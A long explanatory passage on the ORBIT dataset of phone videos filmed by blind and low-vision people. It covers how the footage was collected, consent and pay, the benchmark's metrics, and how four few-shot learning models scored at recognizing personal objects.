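# Daniela Massiceti and the ORBIT dataset for teachable object recognition by blind users

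## Why blind users need a recognizer they can teach

ORBIT (Object Recognition for Blind Image Training) is a public collection of phone videos that blind and low-vision people filmed of their own belongings, including keys, wallets, guide canes, remote controls and Braille readers. Researchers use it to test whether a computer vision model can learn to recognize one person's things from a few videos shot by that person. The benchmark dataset, the portion used for these tests, contains 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people. Daniela Massiceti, then at Microsoft Research, led the paper that introduced ORBIT in 2021 at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference.

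### What a general recognizer misses

Object recognition on phones was already common among blind people when the project began. Seeing AI, a free Microsoft app, describes aloud what the camera sees. For example, a user who points it at a conference table hears a list of laptops, water bottles, power cords and phones. Saqib Shaikh, a blind engineer whose team invented the app, discussed its limits in Microsoft's October 2020 article *Shrinking the 'data desert'*. Shaikh explained that blind people typically keep keys, wallets and canes in the same place. This routine fails when coats end up in a heap at a party, or when someone moves identical garbage bins along the curb. Hearing the word "coat" doesn't help a user find her own in the heap.

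*Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two gaps in general object recognizers. These recognizers find common items such as chairs or the door of a room, but they have no category for a white cane, and they can identify a friend's car or a favorite mug only as a car or a mug. A developer can fix the first gap by adding a category and enough labelled pictures of canes. That doesn't work for telling a woman's keys from her partner's, because both are keys and no training collection contains either set. Cecily Morrison, who led the Microsoft group behind this work, joked on a Microsoft Research podcast in December 2023 that recognizers could already identify carnivores and sombrero hats, which is less useful day to day than finding the TV remote that somebody keeps moving.

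General recognition has improved greatly since 2021, but a better model does not by itself solve the problem of the keys. As late as October 2026, Yu and Kweon (2026) wrote in *ReCoG* that vision-language models (language models that also take in images) recognize a dog but not, without further help, the user's own dog. Xue, Baid and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models*, measured the difference by asking models whether a particular object appeared in a first-person video. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 49% of the time without a reference for the object, which is about chance, and 82% of the time with one. The 49% is hardly a failing of the model, since nobody could pick out a bottle without knowing which bottle was meant. The 82% is encouraging, but the footage came from a general collection of first-person video, so it is weak evidence about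 blurry phone clips from blind users.

Even when given example pictures of a specific object, models can rely on its category instead. According to MIT News' *Method teaches generative AI models to locate personalized objects* (October 2025), researchers from MIT and elsewhere retrained vision-language models on pictures of the same object in several scenes, and found that the models tended to identify a tiger from their earlier training on tigers. The researchers then replaced the label "tiger" with the name "Charlie", so the models had to rely on the pictures. Retraining improved accuracy at locating a specific object by an average of about 12% with ordinary labels and 21% with invented names.

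### Teaching a phone one set of keys

In *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) define a teachable object recognizer as a general recognizer that users can customize to personal objects with a small number of examples they capture themselves. A blind woman could, for example, teach her phone to find her keys. They divide the process into three steps: train, personalize and recognize.

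Before a blind user installs the recognizer, a developer trains its model on a large collection of other people's objects, with only a few examples of each. Her keys are not in the collection. The aim is a model that can quickly learn to recognize new objects.

To personalize the model, she films a few short videos of her keys and names the object. She does the same for her cane, her sunglasses and perhaps her partner's keys, as a separate object. The model adapts to recognize these objects using only these videos.

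Some days later she can't find the keys. She sweeps the phone over the kitchen counter, where they lie between a mug and the mail, in worse light than when she filmed them. For each frame of the video, the model names the best match from her list of objects. Massiceti and colleagues set a task in which the model always chooses from the list, so it would name an object even if the counter were empty, and they leave the case where none of the user's objects is in view to later research. Find My Things, a Microsoft tool that grew out of this work, follows the same pattern. *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* (Morrison, Grayson and colleagues, 2023) shows a user finding a set of keys after teaching them to the app with four videos.

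The hard part is learning from so few examples. Ordinary recognizers learn each category from hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures, far more than a user would film of her keys. Microsoft Research's *Announcing the ORBIT dataset* describes few-shot learning as the branch of machine learning that tries to learn from very few examples, say 1 to 10. With so few, a model can easily learn the wrong thing. Theodorou and colleagues warn about backgrounds in particular. If the keys are always on the same tablecloth, the model may learn to recognize the tablecloth instead.

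Meta-training is a common remedy that gives the model practice at learning from a few examples. The developer picks one person from the training collection, gives the model a few labelled videos of that person's things, and tests it on other videos of the same things. The developer uses the errors on this test to adjust the model's parameters, then repeats the process many times with different videos or a different person. The model will probably never see those objects again after training, but its adjusted parameters are a starting point from which it can learn new objects from a few examples. Researchers therefore describe the method as "learning to learn".

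Teachable recognizers for blind users predate ORBIT. In *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022), Hong, Gandhi and colleagues trace them to two studies from 2017, one by Hernisa Kacorri and colleagues and one by Sosa-García and Odone. They also find the word "teachable" in accessibility research as early as 1998. Groups in 2019 and 2020 added sound or vibration to help users aim the camera. These studies had few participants, and nobody had collected enough footage filmed by blind people to train and test models.

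### What the earlier datasets lacked

Few-shot researchers had plenty of data by 2021, but most of it was unlike anything a blind person would record on a phone. Massiceti and colleagues compared ORBIT with four earlier datasets by the kinds of variation each contains.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Examples per class | Who made the images | Variation in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 1,623 | 32,460 | 20 | 20 sighted people | none of the kinds listed below |
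| miniImageNet | 100 | 60,000 | 600 | Sighted people | lighting, background |
| Meta-Dataset | 4,934 | 52,764,077 | 6 to 340,029 | Sighted people | lighting, background |
| TEgO | 19 | 11,930 | 180 to 487 | One sighted and one blind person | background, viewpoint, framing |
| ORBIT benchmark dataset | 486 | 2,687,934 video frames | 3 to 46 videos | 77 blind or low-vision people | lighting, background, viewpoint, framing, blur |

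Omniglot consists of drawn characters, and miniImageNet of web photographs. In both, every class has the same number of examples, and in every test the model must tell apart a fixed number of classes after a fixed number of examples. But one real user may teach the phone three objects and another ten, with more videos of some objects than of others. Meta-Dataset, which combines ten existing datasets, comes closer to this because the number of classes and examples changes from task to task. However, most of its pictures are ones that sighted people took with the object well in frame and in focus.

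TEgO is the dataset closest to ORBIT in purpose. It was built to test teachable recognizers and contains phone pictures from one blind and one sighted user. It covers only 19 objects in two settings, a plain background and a cluttered one. That is enough to show that the idea can work, but far too little data to build a dependable system.

VizWiz has the opposite strengths. It grew out of an app that let blind people send strangers online a photograph and a question, such as when a carton of milk expires. Massiceti and colleagues count 31,173 images from 11,045 blind or low-vision users, far more people than ORBIT recruited. The images came with questions, answers and captions, but they had no object labels and were not grouped into several views of the same belonging, which a few-shot model needs. Other researchers have since labelled 8,900 of the images with 200 everyday categories, but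 Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) found in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* that none of these categories was a disability object, such as a guide cane.

By 2021 the older tests had also become too easy to separate good methods from better ones. According to Microsoft's announcement, the best accuracy was above 99% on Omniglot, above 90% on miniImageNet and above 75% on Meta-Dataset. But when Massiceti and colleagues meta-trained four models on Meta-Dataset and tested them on ORBIT's simplest videos, accuracy was 6 to 28 percentage points lower than for the same models meta-trained on ORBIT. Some of that gap exists because the ORBIT-trained models were tested on the kind of data they had trained on, and the switch from photographs to video probably lowered accuracy too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of messy footage. Still,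 the gap makes it hard to argue that the existing datasets were good enough.

### The team and its case for teachable AI

Massiceti trained as an engineer in Cape Town and took a doctorate in computer vision at Oxford, according to her former profile at Microsoft Research. She was a senior researcher there until she joined the design-software company Canva in February 2026, according to her own site. On a Microsoft Research podcast (2024), she traced the idea of a teachable recognizer to PeopleLens, a head-worn camera that described the people nearby to blind children. The team soon saw that each wearer wanted something different from it. Personalization is hard to study in social situations, so the researchers looked for about the simplest technology that would let them study it and settled on object recognition.

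Nine people wrote the ICCV paper. Massiceti, Edward Cutrell, Katja Hofmann and Cecily Morrison worked at Microsoft Research. Lida Theodorou, Matthew Tobias Harris and Simone Stumpf worked at City, University of London, Luisa Zintgraf at Oxford and John Bronskill at Cambridge. Stumpf led the overall ORBIT project, with funding from Microsoft's AI for Accessibility program.

All of them except Bronskill also co-wrote a companion paper, led by Theodorou and published the same month at ASSETS, a conference on computing and accessibility. The ICCV paper presents the dataset and the benchmark for machine learning researchers. The ASSETS paper explains how the team developed a filming procedure that blind people could follow, and includes eight questions for anyone planning a similar collection. Theodorou and colleagues call their approach disability-first, meaning that it serves a disabled community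 first and may then prove useful to everyone. They contrast it with the usual practice of building a mainstream dataset and adapting it for disabled users afterward.

Massiceti made the wider argument in "Bucket of me", a talk at the Microsoft Research Summit on October 19, 2021. According to the published abstract, *Research talk* (2021), AI systems sort people into coarse categories, which disadvantages millions of people whose identities don't fit one. She argued that few-shot learning lets people create their own "bucket" by choosing the data that represents them. Her group, the Teachable AI Experiences team, acknowledges on its project page, *Teachable AI Experiences (Tai X)* (2022), that developers can expand their datasets and adjust their algorithms to include more cultures, incomes and abilities, but says this "doesn't scale to everyone on the planet". As Morrison explained on the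 2023 podcast, blind people differ in how much they see, when they lost their sight and whether they have other disabilities, so a system designed for blind people in general will suit many of them badly.

The talk was about categories of people, so ORBIT, which deals with objects, doesn't prove that a shopping or healthcare system could adapt to who a woman is just because a recognizer can learn her keys. For objects, there is evidence for the claim about scale. In their 2023 paper, Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on frames from ORBIT. In cluttered scenes, CLIP picked the right name out of 20 for 51% of frames showing ordinary objects and 26% of frames showing disability objects. Versions with larger training sets did better on both, but the gap stayed roughly the same.

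Teachable AI still needs data, because a model has to practice on other people's videos before it reaches the user. Martin Grayson, an engineer on the team, said on the 2024 podcast that established datasets lacked both blind people's belongings and their ways of holding a phone. ORBIT itself expands the data, so the argument holds up best in a narrower form: if footage from a modest number of blind people can teach a model how to adapt, the training data doesn't have to include every user's belongings.

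Teaching also takes time, and blind users cannot look through their photographs to see what went wrong. Hong and colleagues built an app that reported after each photograph whether the object was too small or cut off, the picture was blurred, or a hand was in it. Twelve blind people tried it at home, taking 30 photographs of each object. They found the reports useful, but many found the training tedious.

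## How blind and low-vision people filmed the videos

### Why video, and what the pilot changed

The ORBIT team asked for short videos because a blind person taking a single photograph can easily miss the object. In a video, some frames will probably show the object even if the phone is not always pointed at it, and researchers can discard the rest. Theodorou and colleagues add that a moving camera captures an object's three-dimensional shape, which a model may be able to use. Massiceti and colleagues hypothesized that video would take less effort than repeated attempts at one good photograph. Both phases of the collection used only video, so the project provides no direct comparison with photographs.

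As far as the team knew, nobody had studied how blind people film. The researchers began with a pilot, visiting eight blind or low-vision people at home for 90 minutes each. Every participant filmed five objects, making two videos of each to teach a recognizer and three to test it. The pilot produced 193 videos, according to *Where's my stuff?*, a Microsoft blog post the team used to recruit for the next phase.

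For the teaching videos, participants tried two techniques: starting close to the object and slowly pulling the phone back, and showing the object from several sides. Both kept objects in frame, although they usually worked better for small objects than large ones. People who turned an object in their hand covered part of it, so the team recommended turning it on a surface. The team also combined the two techniques into a single video and wrote separate instructions for objects too large to turn.

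In their testing videos, some participants panned across the room until they reached the object, then held the phone still or zoomed in. They knew where to stop because they had placed the object themselves. Theodorou and colleagues worried that a model might learn from such videos that objects appear only in the last few seconds, so they told later collectors to film a whole scene containing the object and other things.

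The pilot made data collection look easier than it was. Participants had no trouble thinking of objects, so the team asked for ten per person in the next phase, which was too many. The pilot videos also contained no blurred or badly lit objects. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that good phone cameras or the researcher's presence may explain this.

### Filming with one hand on the table

The published dataset contains clean videos, which show one object alone on a clear surface, and clutter videos, which show it among other things. The team called them "training" and "testing" videos when it spoke to collectors. To film a clean video of her keys, a collector went through these steps:

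1. She put the keys on an empty surface and rested one hand beside them. This anchor hand gave her something to aim at, because she could point the phone toward her own hand without seeing it.
2. She held the phone in her other hand, brought it as close to the keys as possible and started recording.
3. She slowly drew the phone back until it reached her body at about shoulder height.
4. She turned the keys so that a different side faced her, and returned the phone to the anchor hand.
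5. She repeated the movement for the other sides, then stopped recording.

She then filmed the keys on several other surfaces, so that the background changed from video to video. For a front door or a car, she moved to a new position instead of turning the object.

For a clutter video, the collector slowly drew the phone back only once, keeping her anchor hand somewhere in the scene. In Phase 1, she created the clutter by placing at least five other items around the object. She also filmed a panning video, taking her hand away and turning her upper body from right to left. In Phase 2, she filmed the object where she normally kept it, then again from another position.

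Collectors recorded all their videos with ORBIT Camera, an iPhone and iPad app that the team designed to work with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. They typed a name for each object, which became the label on all its videos. During filming, the app ticked every five seconds to help them time each turn of the object. A double tick and a vibration signaled when to stop.

In Phase 1 the app limited recordings to two minutes. Some collectors worried about quality and filmed more or longer videos than the team needed. For Phase 2 the team cut the limit to 30 seconds for clean videos and 20 seconds for clutter videos, and gave each object seven slots to fill. It also strengthened the sounds and vibrations and had VoiceOver read out the right instructions at each stage. According to ORBIT's guide for collectors, *Phase 2 data collection*, the app uploaded videos only while the phone was charging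 on Wi-Fi. Some people still had crashes, audio faults or failed uploads, which the team found hard to fix without access to their phones.

### From ten objects to five

The team redesigned the task between the phases because too few people had finished it. The table gives the figures from Theodorou and colleagues.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where collectors lived | UK | English-speaking countries worldwide |
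| Objects requested | 10, at least 2 of them large or immovable | 5 of any kind |
| Clean videos per object | 6 | 5 |
| Clutter videos per object | 1 zoom-out, 1 panning | 2 zoom-out |
| Videos requested per person | 80 | 35 |
| Reward for finishing | £50 Amazon voucher | £25 to a charity; in the second round, £25 to the collector |
| Recruitment goal | 100 people | 125, reduced from 300 |
| People who contributed | 48 | 52 |
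| Videos received | 3,448 of 390 objects | 1,380 of 271 objects |

Phase 1 collectors were asked for 80 videos each and sent about 72 on average, but many of these were surplus videos of the same objects. Theodorou and colleagues counted an object as complete once it had six clean videos and one clutter video of each kind. Only 2 of the 48 collectors completed ten objects. Eleven completed eight or more, and 17 completed none. About 17% of collectors filmed no clutter videos, so the researchers had no videos for testing a model that had learned those collectors' objects.

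Before asking collectors for fewer videos, the team used a few-shot model to estimate how much accuracy would drop. Accuracy was 36.21% with one clean video per object, 43.57% with two, 46.61% with four and 46.32% with six. A sixth video evidently did not justify the extra filming time, and the team settled on five, partly because this matched the new number of objects and was easier to remember. Massiceti and colleagues later found that accuracy leveled off similarly between four and six videos, even when they kept the total number of frames constant.

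The case for asking each person for five objects was weaker. A model trained on everyone's full collection reached 46.32% accuracy, while one trained on at most five objects per person reached 41.18% on the same kind of test. Theodorou and colleagues considered this loss relatively small and expected better training methods to reduce it, but it was larger than the gain from raising the number of clean videos from two to four. The team accepted some loss of accuracy so that more people might finish the task.

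Accuracy was 46.32% with zoom-out clutter videos and 27.20% with panning ones. In a panning video the object is out of view most of the time, but the model still had to name an object in every frame. To score it fairly, the team would have had to pay sighted people to mark the frames in which the object appeared. Phase 2 therefore used only the zoom-out technique. The team also told collectors to film the clutter videos first, so that fewer people would leave them out.

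The number of people who downloaded the app but recorded nothing rose from 21 in Phase 1 to 32 in Phase 2. Theodorou and colleagues report that total drop-outs fell from 64 to 32, but the Phase 1 total also includes 43 people who left after receiving the instructions. These figures therefore don't quite support their suggestion that simpler instructions helped. Better evidence for the new procedure is that most Phase 2 contributors finished their videos and that they filmed both kinds.

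Support from a charity may have affected how many videos people sent more than the instructions did. In the first round of Phase 2, which the team advertised through podcasts and social media, 21 people sent an average of 20 videos each. In the second round, a charity recruited people through its work-preparation program, helped them with the app and paid them directly. The 31 collectors in that round averaged 31 videos each, close to the 35 requested. Because the recruitment, help and payment all changed at once, it is unclear which of them led to the increase.

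The collection was far smaller than the team had planned. In its recruitment post, Microsoft had said it wanted about 100 people for Phase 1 and about 1,000 for Phase 2.

### Blur, hands and unusual belongings

The finished collection is much messier than the pilot. Some objects are blurred because the phone or the object moved, and some are partly or wholly outside the frame. Others are too close to the camera, too far away, in shadow or in harsh light. The filming technique probably contributes, because a phone that starts right next to a set of keys can show only part of them, and a hand kept beside a small object as an anchor can easily block it. Microsoft Research's announcement includes frames of a set of keys cut off by the edge of the picture, a watering can with a hand in front of it, an off-center face mask and an upside-down pet brush.

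The team wanted this variation, so it told collectors that their videos did not need to be perfect and that it was important to film without sighted helpers.

Later, annotators at the company Enlabeler labelled the problems in every frame of the clean videos. The README for the project's code lists seven labels: object not present, framing, viewpoint, blur, occlusion (something blocks the object), overexposed and underexposed. A frame can have several of them. In their 2023 study of CLIP, Massiceti and colleagues used all the labels except "object not present" and found that the model was particularly sensitive to occlusion and poor lighting. In the clutter videos, annotators drew a box around the target object in each frame or marked the object as missing, but did not label blur or lighting. Researchers can therefore use the labels to count blurred frames in the videos that teach a model,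 but would have to label the test videos themselves.

Keys, remote controls, wallets, canes and headphones were among the most common objects. Massiceti and colleagues sorted the benchmark's 486 objects into 122 groups of similar things, and more than half of the groups contained only one object. Collectors also filmed an insulin pen, a tambourine, a banana, fish food, a miter saw and a bus stop in Ottawa. The unfiltered dataset includes two artificial eyes, one blue and one green. Labels kept the collectors' wording and typing errors, such as "white came" for a white cane.

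Most of the belongings that participants filmed are ordinary. In the 2023 study, annotators classified 55 of the 486 objects as assisting blind people, including 42 that only blind people use, such as liquid level indicators.

### How realistic the footage is

The ORBIT Camera app recorded videos but didn't recognize objects because, according to Theodorou and colleagues, few-shot models were not yet accurate or efficient enough for the team to offer even a prototype. People filmed their keys because researchers had asked them to, and usually not because they had lost them. Massiceti and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the dataset as highly representative of the situations that blind people encounter. They repeated the claim in 2023, on the grounds that the videos came from a real-world assistive app for recognizing personal objects.

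The videos are fairly realistic because collectors used their own phones in their everyday surroundings. But a researcher watched every video and rejected any in which the object never appeared. This excluded an obvious real-world failure, where the user misses the object completely. Theodorou and colleagues say this was the only quality requirement, yet in Phase 2 the team also asked collectors to refilm some videos shot at night in very low light. A blind user may not notice that a room is dark, so those videos would have made useful tests.

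In the clutter videos, the search for an object is less realistic than the images. Phase 1 collectors arranged the scenes themselves, and Phase 2 collectors filmed objects where they normally kept them, so they usually knew where to put the anchor hand and point the phone. As a result, the target is in frame for about 95% of an average clutter video. Someone sweeping a phone around a room for lost keys would film mostly furniture. Panning videos come closer to that situation, but the benchmark dataset leaves out all 504 of them. The clutter videos are a good test of whether a model can recognize an object once a blind person has pointed the phone roughly at it.

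Massiceti and colleagues dropped the panning videos to keep the two phases consistent. They also removed 20 videos shorter than a second, which they assumed were mistakes, and 387 videos of objects that lacked the minimum of two clean videos and one clutter video. This filtering reduced the dataset from 4,733 videos by 97 collectors to a benchmark of 3,822 videos by 77 collectors. The benchmark contains 2,996 clean videos, averaging about 26 seconds, and 826 clutter videos, averaging about 15 seconds.

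Twelve of the 77 people had only one object each, too few to test whether a recognizer can tell a person's objects apart. The researchers merged these people's contributions with one another's, or with those of people who had two objects, until every "user" had at least three. They divided the resulting 67 users into training, validation and test groups. A few of these users are combinations of several people with different homes and ways of filming, so 67 is not the number of blind people in the benchmark, though some papers report it as such.

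The two 2021 papers also give slightly different dates and numbers of collectors for the two phases of filming. Theodorou and colleagues report that Phase 1 ran from May to mid-July 2020, with 48 collectors, and Phase 2 from mid-October to November 2020 and in January 2021, with 52. Massiceti and colleagues give June to August 2020 and November 2020 to January 2021, with 49 collectors in each phase. The project's home page, ORBIT, also gives 48 and 52. Stevenson's May 2020 article, *ORBIT project is working with UK's blind and low vision people*, describes recruitment as already under way, which fits the earlier start. Neither pair of counts adds up to the 97 collectors in the unfiltered dataset, but the differences are too small to affect how anyone uses the videos.

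### Consent, pay and who took part

Before filming, collectors consented in the app to their videos becoming part of an open dataset. An ethics committee at City, University of London approved the pilot and both phases. The team collected no sound or metadata from the videos and encrypted the personal details entered on the consent form. City keeps identifying information for ten years after the study, according to ORBIT's privacy statement.

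Collectors may withdraw at any time and ask the researchers to delete their data from the server. But the researchers released the dataset on April 7, 2021, under a license that lets anyone share and adapt it, even commercially, so they can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

Blind people can't easily check whether a video reveals who they are, so the researchers looked for faces in the background, names on cards, license plates and reflections in shiny surfaces. They deleted videos with such details and asked for new ones, or occasionally cut out those frames. Checking took about an hour per 100 videos, or roughly 48 hours for the 4,828 videos from both phases. Theodorou and colleagues estimate that checking videos from 300 collectors, each filming five objects, would take more than 100 hours.

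After Phase 1, the team replaced vouchers with charity donations to emphasize the benefit to blind people as a group, but several collectors complained that they wanted to be paid themselves. Some expected larger amounts, depending on where they lived and what other projects had offered. In Phase 2, collectors earned the £25 donation only if they finished all 35 videos. The estimated time for this was one hour in the main guide and two in another version of ORBIT's instructions. The second round attracted fewer people than the charity had expected even though it paid them directly, so money was probably not the only obstacle.

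The requirements also narrowed who could take part. Collectors had to be over 18 and have an iPhone or iPad with iOS 13.2 or later, according to Vision Australia (2020), a charity that advertised the project. They also needed a stable internet connection. Most came from high-income countries, mainly the UK, Canada, the United States and Australia. Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements excluded Android users and people with cheaper phones or no broadband. They noticed that Phase 1 collectors tended to be older and already comfortable with AI apps. ORBIT-India later moved the procedure to Android and translated it into Hindi, according to a summary by a11y-paradise.

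The effect of this skew is hard to measure because the dataset doesn't include collectors' age, gender or degree of sight. Researchers can see that a model does badly on one person's videos, but not whether it generally does worse for people with no sight than for people with some.

Theodorou and colleagues warn against "drive-by" data collection, in which researchers take videos from people who see no benefit. They expect this to damage relations with disabled people, some of whom may first encounter AI through such a project. They recommend including disabled researchers in the team and making sure the community receives useful technology in return. The warning also applied to their own project, since the team had told collectors that the first use of their videos would be to build an app that could find their things.

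## How the benchmark works and what the first models scored

### One user's task

In the ORBIT benchmark, a model learns to recognize a person's objects from some of that person's videos, then names the object in every frame of the others. Massiceti and colleagues describe each user's task with three sets. *P* is the list of the user's objects, such as her keys, cane and wallet. The context set, *C*, holds the videos the model learns from, each labeled with the name of the object it shows. The target set, *T*, holds the videos used to test the model.

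Personalizing the model means using *C* to produce parameters, θ, that are specific to her. For each frame *v* of a target video, the personalized model *f* gives every object *p* on her list a score, and its answer is the object with the highest score:

answer(*v*) = the *p* in *P* that maximizes *f*(*v*, *p*; θ)

The answer is the object with the highest score, and there is no minimum score. If the keys score 0.6, the wallet 0.3 and the cane 0.1, the answer is "keys". It would also be "keys" if the scores were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. In the first experiments, each answer used the current frame and the seven before it, about a quarter of a second of video.

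### New people, mostly familiar kinds of object

The researchers divided the 67 users into 44 for training (278 objects), 6 for validation, which means checking a model during development (50 objects), and 17 for the final test (158 objects). To keep the test hard, they drew the validation and test users at random from the 53 people who had at least five objects. Test users average about nine objects each, so a model that guessed at random would be right roughly 11% of the time.

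ORBIT tests models on people who were not in the training data, whereas few-shot benchmarks usually test them on new classes, such as birds and lamps after training on dogs and chairs. The model has never seen a test user's keys, kitchen or way of holding a phone, but it has probably seen other keys. The paper's appendix sorts the test users' belongings into 67 groups of similar things, and 52 of those groups also occur among the training users. This overlap is realistic, because most new users will own keys and a remote control too, but it makes ORBIT a weaker test of how a model copes with a kind of object it has never seen.

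One person's belongings can be hard to tell apart. The test users' objects include measuring cups of several sizes and marker pens in five colors. A test built from randomly chosen classes would rarely include such similar objects together.

Grouping objects by person matters for testing but made little difference in training. When Massiceti and colleagues mixed different people's objects in the training tasks, frame accuracy on clutter videos changed by less than one percentage point for each of their four models.

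### Scoring a video of keys

The benchmark has two evaluations, and in both the model learns a user's objects from clean videos, which show each object alone. The clean evaluation is a simple check that tests the model on other clean videos by the same user. The clutter evaluation tests it on that user's clutter videos. Massiceti and colleagues treat clutter as the main evaluation because a user would teach the phone one object at a time, then look for it among other things.

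Three measures describe how well the model does on a video. Suppose a clutter video of keys lasts 15 seconds, or 450 frames. The model is wrong on the first 45 frames, and it answers "keys" in 270 altogether.

- Frame accuracy is the share of frames with the right answer: 270 out of 450, or 60%. This is the benchmark's main measure.
- Frames-to-recognition is the share of the video that passes before the first right answer: 45 out of 450, or 10%. Lower is better.
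- Video accuracy depends on the most frequent answer. Here that is "keys", so the video counts as correct.

Frames-to-recognition is meant to show how long a user would have to point the phone at a scene. It is a generous measure because it stops at the first correct answer, and the user can't tell which answer that is. A model that kept switching between the names of all her objects would soon reach the right one and score well despite being useless to her.

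The benchmark also counts the multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network, that a model needs to personalize to one user. This count indicates whether a phone could do the work itself or would need a server. A final measure is the model's number of parameters, which determines how much storage and memory it takes up.

### Four ways to personalize

Massiceti and colleagues tested four models, chosen to cover the main approaches to few-shot learning. All four use ResNet-18, a fairly small image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-18 is the feature extractor, which turns each frame into a list of numbers, called features, that a classifier uses to pick an object. The models differ in what they change for a new user.

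ProtoNets changes the least. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) describes the method, which represents each class by the average of its examples. The model averages the features from all the clips of a user's keys to get a "prototype" for the keys, does the same for her other objects, and matches each new frame to the nearest prototype. Meta-training adjusts the feature extractor so that this simple comparison works well.

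CNAPs uses a second network to generate parameters from the user's context set. Some of these form the classifier, and others adjust the feature extractor, whose original parameters stay fixed. The second network learns to generate these parameters during meta-training.

MAML learns starting parameters that need only 15 gradient steps to adapt to a new user. Each step changes the parameters slightly to reduce the model's errors on that user's context set. Meta-training repeats this process on the training users and adjusts the starting parameters to make the adapted models more accurate.

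FineTuner uses ordinary training instead of meta-training. The researchers trained its feature extractor to sort the training users' objects into 100 groups, such as keys and wallets. For each new user, they kept the extractor fixed and trained a new classifier on that user's context set with 50 gradient steps.

| | ProtoNets | CNAPs | MAML | FineTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frame accuracy | 65.16% | 66.15% | 70.58% | 69.47% |
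| Clutter frame accuracy | 50.34% | 51.47% | 51.67% | 53.73% |
| Drop from clean to clutter, in points | 14.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 15.7 |
| Clean video accuracy | 81.88% | 79.56% | 80.88% | 79.67% |
| Clutter video accuracy | 59.93% | 59.53% | 57.87% | 63.07% |
| Clutter frames-to-recognition | 14.93% | 17.87% | 20.95% | 14.44% |
| Trillion MACs to personalize (clutter) | 3.53 | 3.87 | 105.99 | 353.30 |
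| Parameters, in millions | 11.17 | 12.75 | 11.17 | 11.17 |

In cluttered scenes, all four models did far better than random guessing but still got nearly half the frames wrong. Massiceti and colleagues write that performance fell by 10 to 15 percentage points between the clean and clutter evaluations, but their results show larger drops, of about 15 to 19 points in frame accuracy and 17 to 23 in video accuracy. Even with the object alone on a clear surface, the models got about a third of frames wrong.

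The researchers put the best possible frame accuracy in cluttered scenes at 95.31%, because the target object is out of view in the remaining frames. A model could score higher, since every frame carries the label of its video. If the video is of keys, the answer "keys" is marked correct even when the camera shows only a bare table. The models scored more than 40 points below this ceiling, so the difference hardly matters.

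FineTuner had the highest clutter accuracy but needed about 100 times as much computation as ProtoNets to personalize. ProtoNets runs the context set through the network once, while the count for FineTuner matches 50 steps with two passes each, one to compute answers and one to work out corrections. Since FineTuner's feature extractor doesn't change during personalization, a developer could in principle compute the features once and reuse them, which would remove most of the extra computation. This wouldn't work for MAML, because its feature extractor changes at every step.

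Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) timed the same models in *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* and found that personalizing took 0.73 seconds with ProtoNets, 0.98 with CNAPs, 37 with MAML and 54 with FineTuner. A minute's wait would be tolerable for someone who teaches her phone a few objects once, but tiresome if she often adds new ones.

### Training on other people's photographs

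Training the four models on Meta-Dataset instead of ORBIT lowered their accuracy by very different amounts, although they still personalized to each test user's clean videos. The table gives each model's frame accuracy and, in brackets, the drop in points from training on ORBIT.

| Trained on Meta-Dataset | Clean videos | Clutter videos |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoNets | 58.98% (6.2) | 46.97% (3.4) |
| CNAPs | 51.86% (14.3) | 41.59% (9.9) |
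| MAML | 42.55% (28.0) | 24.35% (27.3) |
| FineTuner | 61.01% (8.5) | 48.45% (5.3) |

The researchers emphasize the results on clean videos and conclude that existing few-shot datasets may not be enough for real-world use. The evidence for this is strong with MAML and CNAPs, probably because both learn a procedure for adapting, and a procedure learned on tidy photographs transfers badly to shaky video. The evidence is weaker with ProtoNets and FineTuner, especially on cluttered videos, the evaluation that matters most. There, training on ORBIT raised their scores by only 3 to 5 points over training on photographs unrelated to blind users.

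### Different users, more videos, more objects

Accuracy varied widely between users with all four models. With ProtoNets, frame accuracy in clutter was as low as 25% for some test users, about half the overall figure. Part of this variation must come from the task itself, since twelve objects are harder to tell apart than five. Similar-looking belongings, poor light and unsteady filming could also contribute. The researchers did not separate these causes, so it is unclear from the results whether better filming instructions or a better model would do more to help the users with the lowest accuracy.

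The plateau at four to six training videos per object was clearest for CNAPs. With the number of frames fixed at 96 per object, its frame accuracy in clutter was 40.53% after training on one video per object, 46.19% with two, 49.23% with four and 49.44% with six. ProtoNets followed the same pattern, while FineTuner was still improving at six videos and MAML did best at four. Because the number of frames stayed the same, the gain came from showing objects on different surfaces and in different light, which helped more than extra frames of one scene. The experiment changed only the training tasks, so it doesn't show how many videos a new user should film.

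The number of objects had a bigger effect. The researchers limited each user to two, four, six or eight objects in both training and testing, and again measured frame accuracy in clutter.

| Objects per user | ProtoNets | CNAPs | MAML | FineTuner | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.38% | 77.08% | 78.98% | 79.68% | 50% |
| 4 | 56.36% | 63.85% | 61.82% | 62.47% | 25% |
| 6 | 54.28% | 57.10% | 58.64% | 58.86% | 17% |
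| 8 | 48.34% | 54.00% | 51.01% | 52.34% | 13% |

Some decline in accuracy is inevitable as the list of objects grows, because a longer list offers more ways to be wrong. Compared with guessing, the models did better with eight objects than with two. But a user cares about how often the phone is right, and she will probably teach it more objects over the years. Models trained on at most six objects per user did about as well on the test users' full lists, of up to twelve objects, as models trained without a limit, so training does not need to cover lists as long as the user's.

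### Small frames and a forced choice

To save memory, the researchers shrank each frame of the collectors' videos from 1,080 by 1,080 pixels to 84 by 84, less than 1% of the original pixel count. A meta-trained model generally has to process a user's whole context set before it can learn from its errors, so large images quickly exceed a graphics processor's memory.

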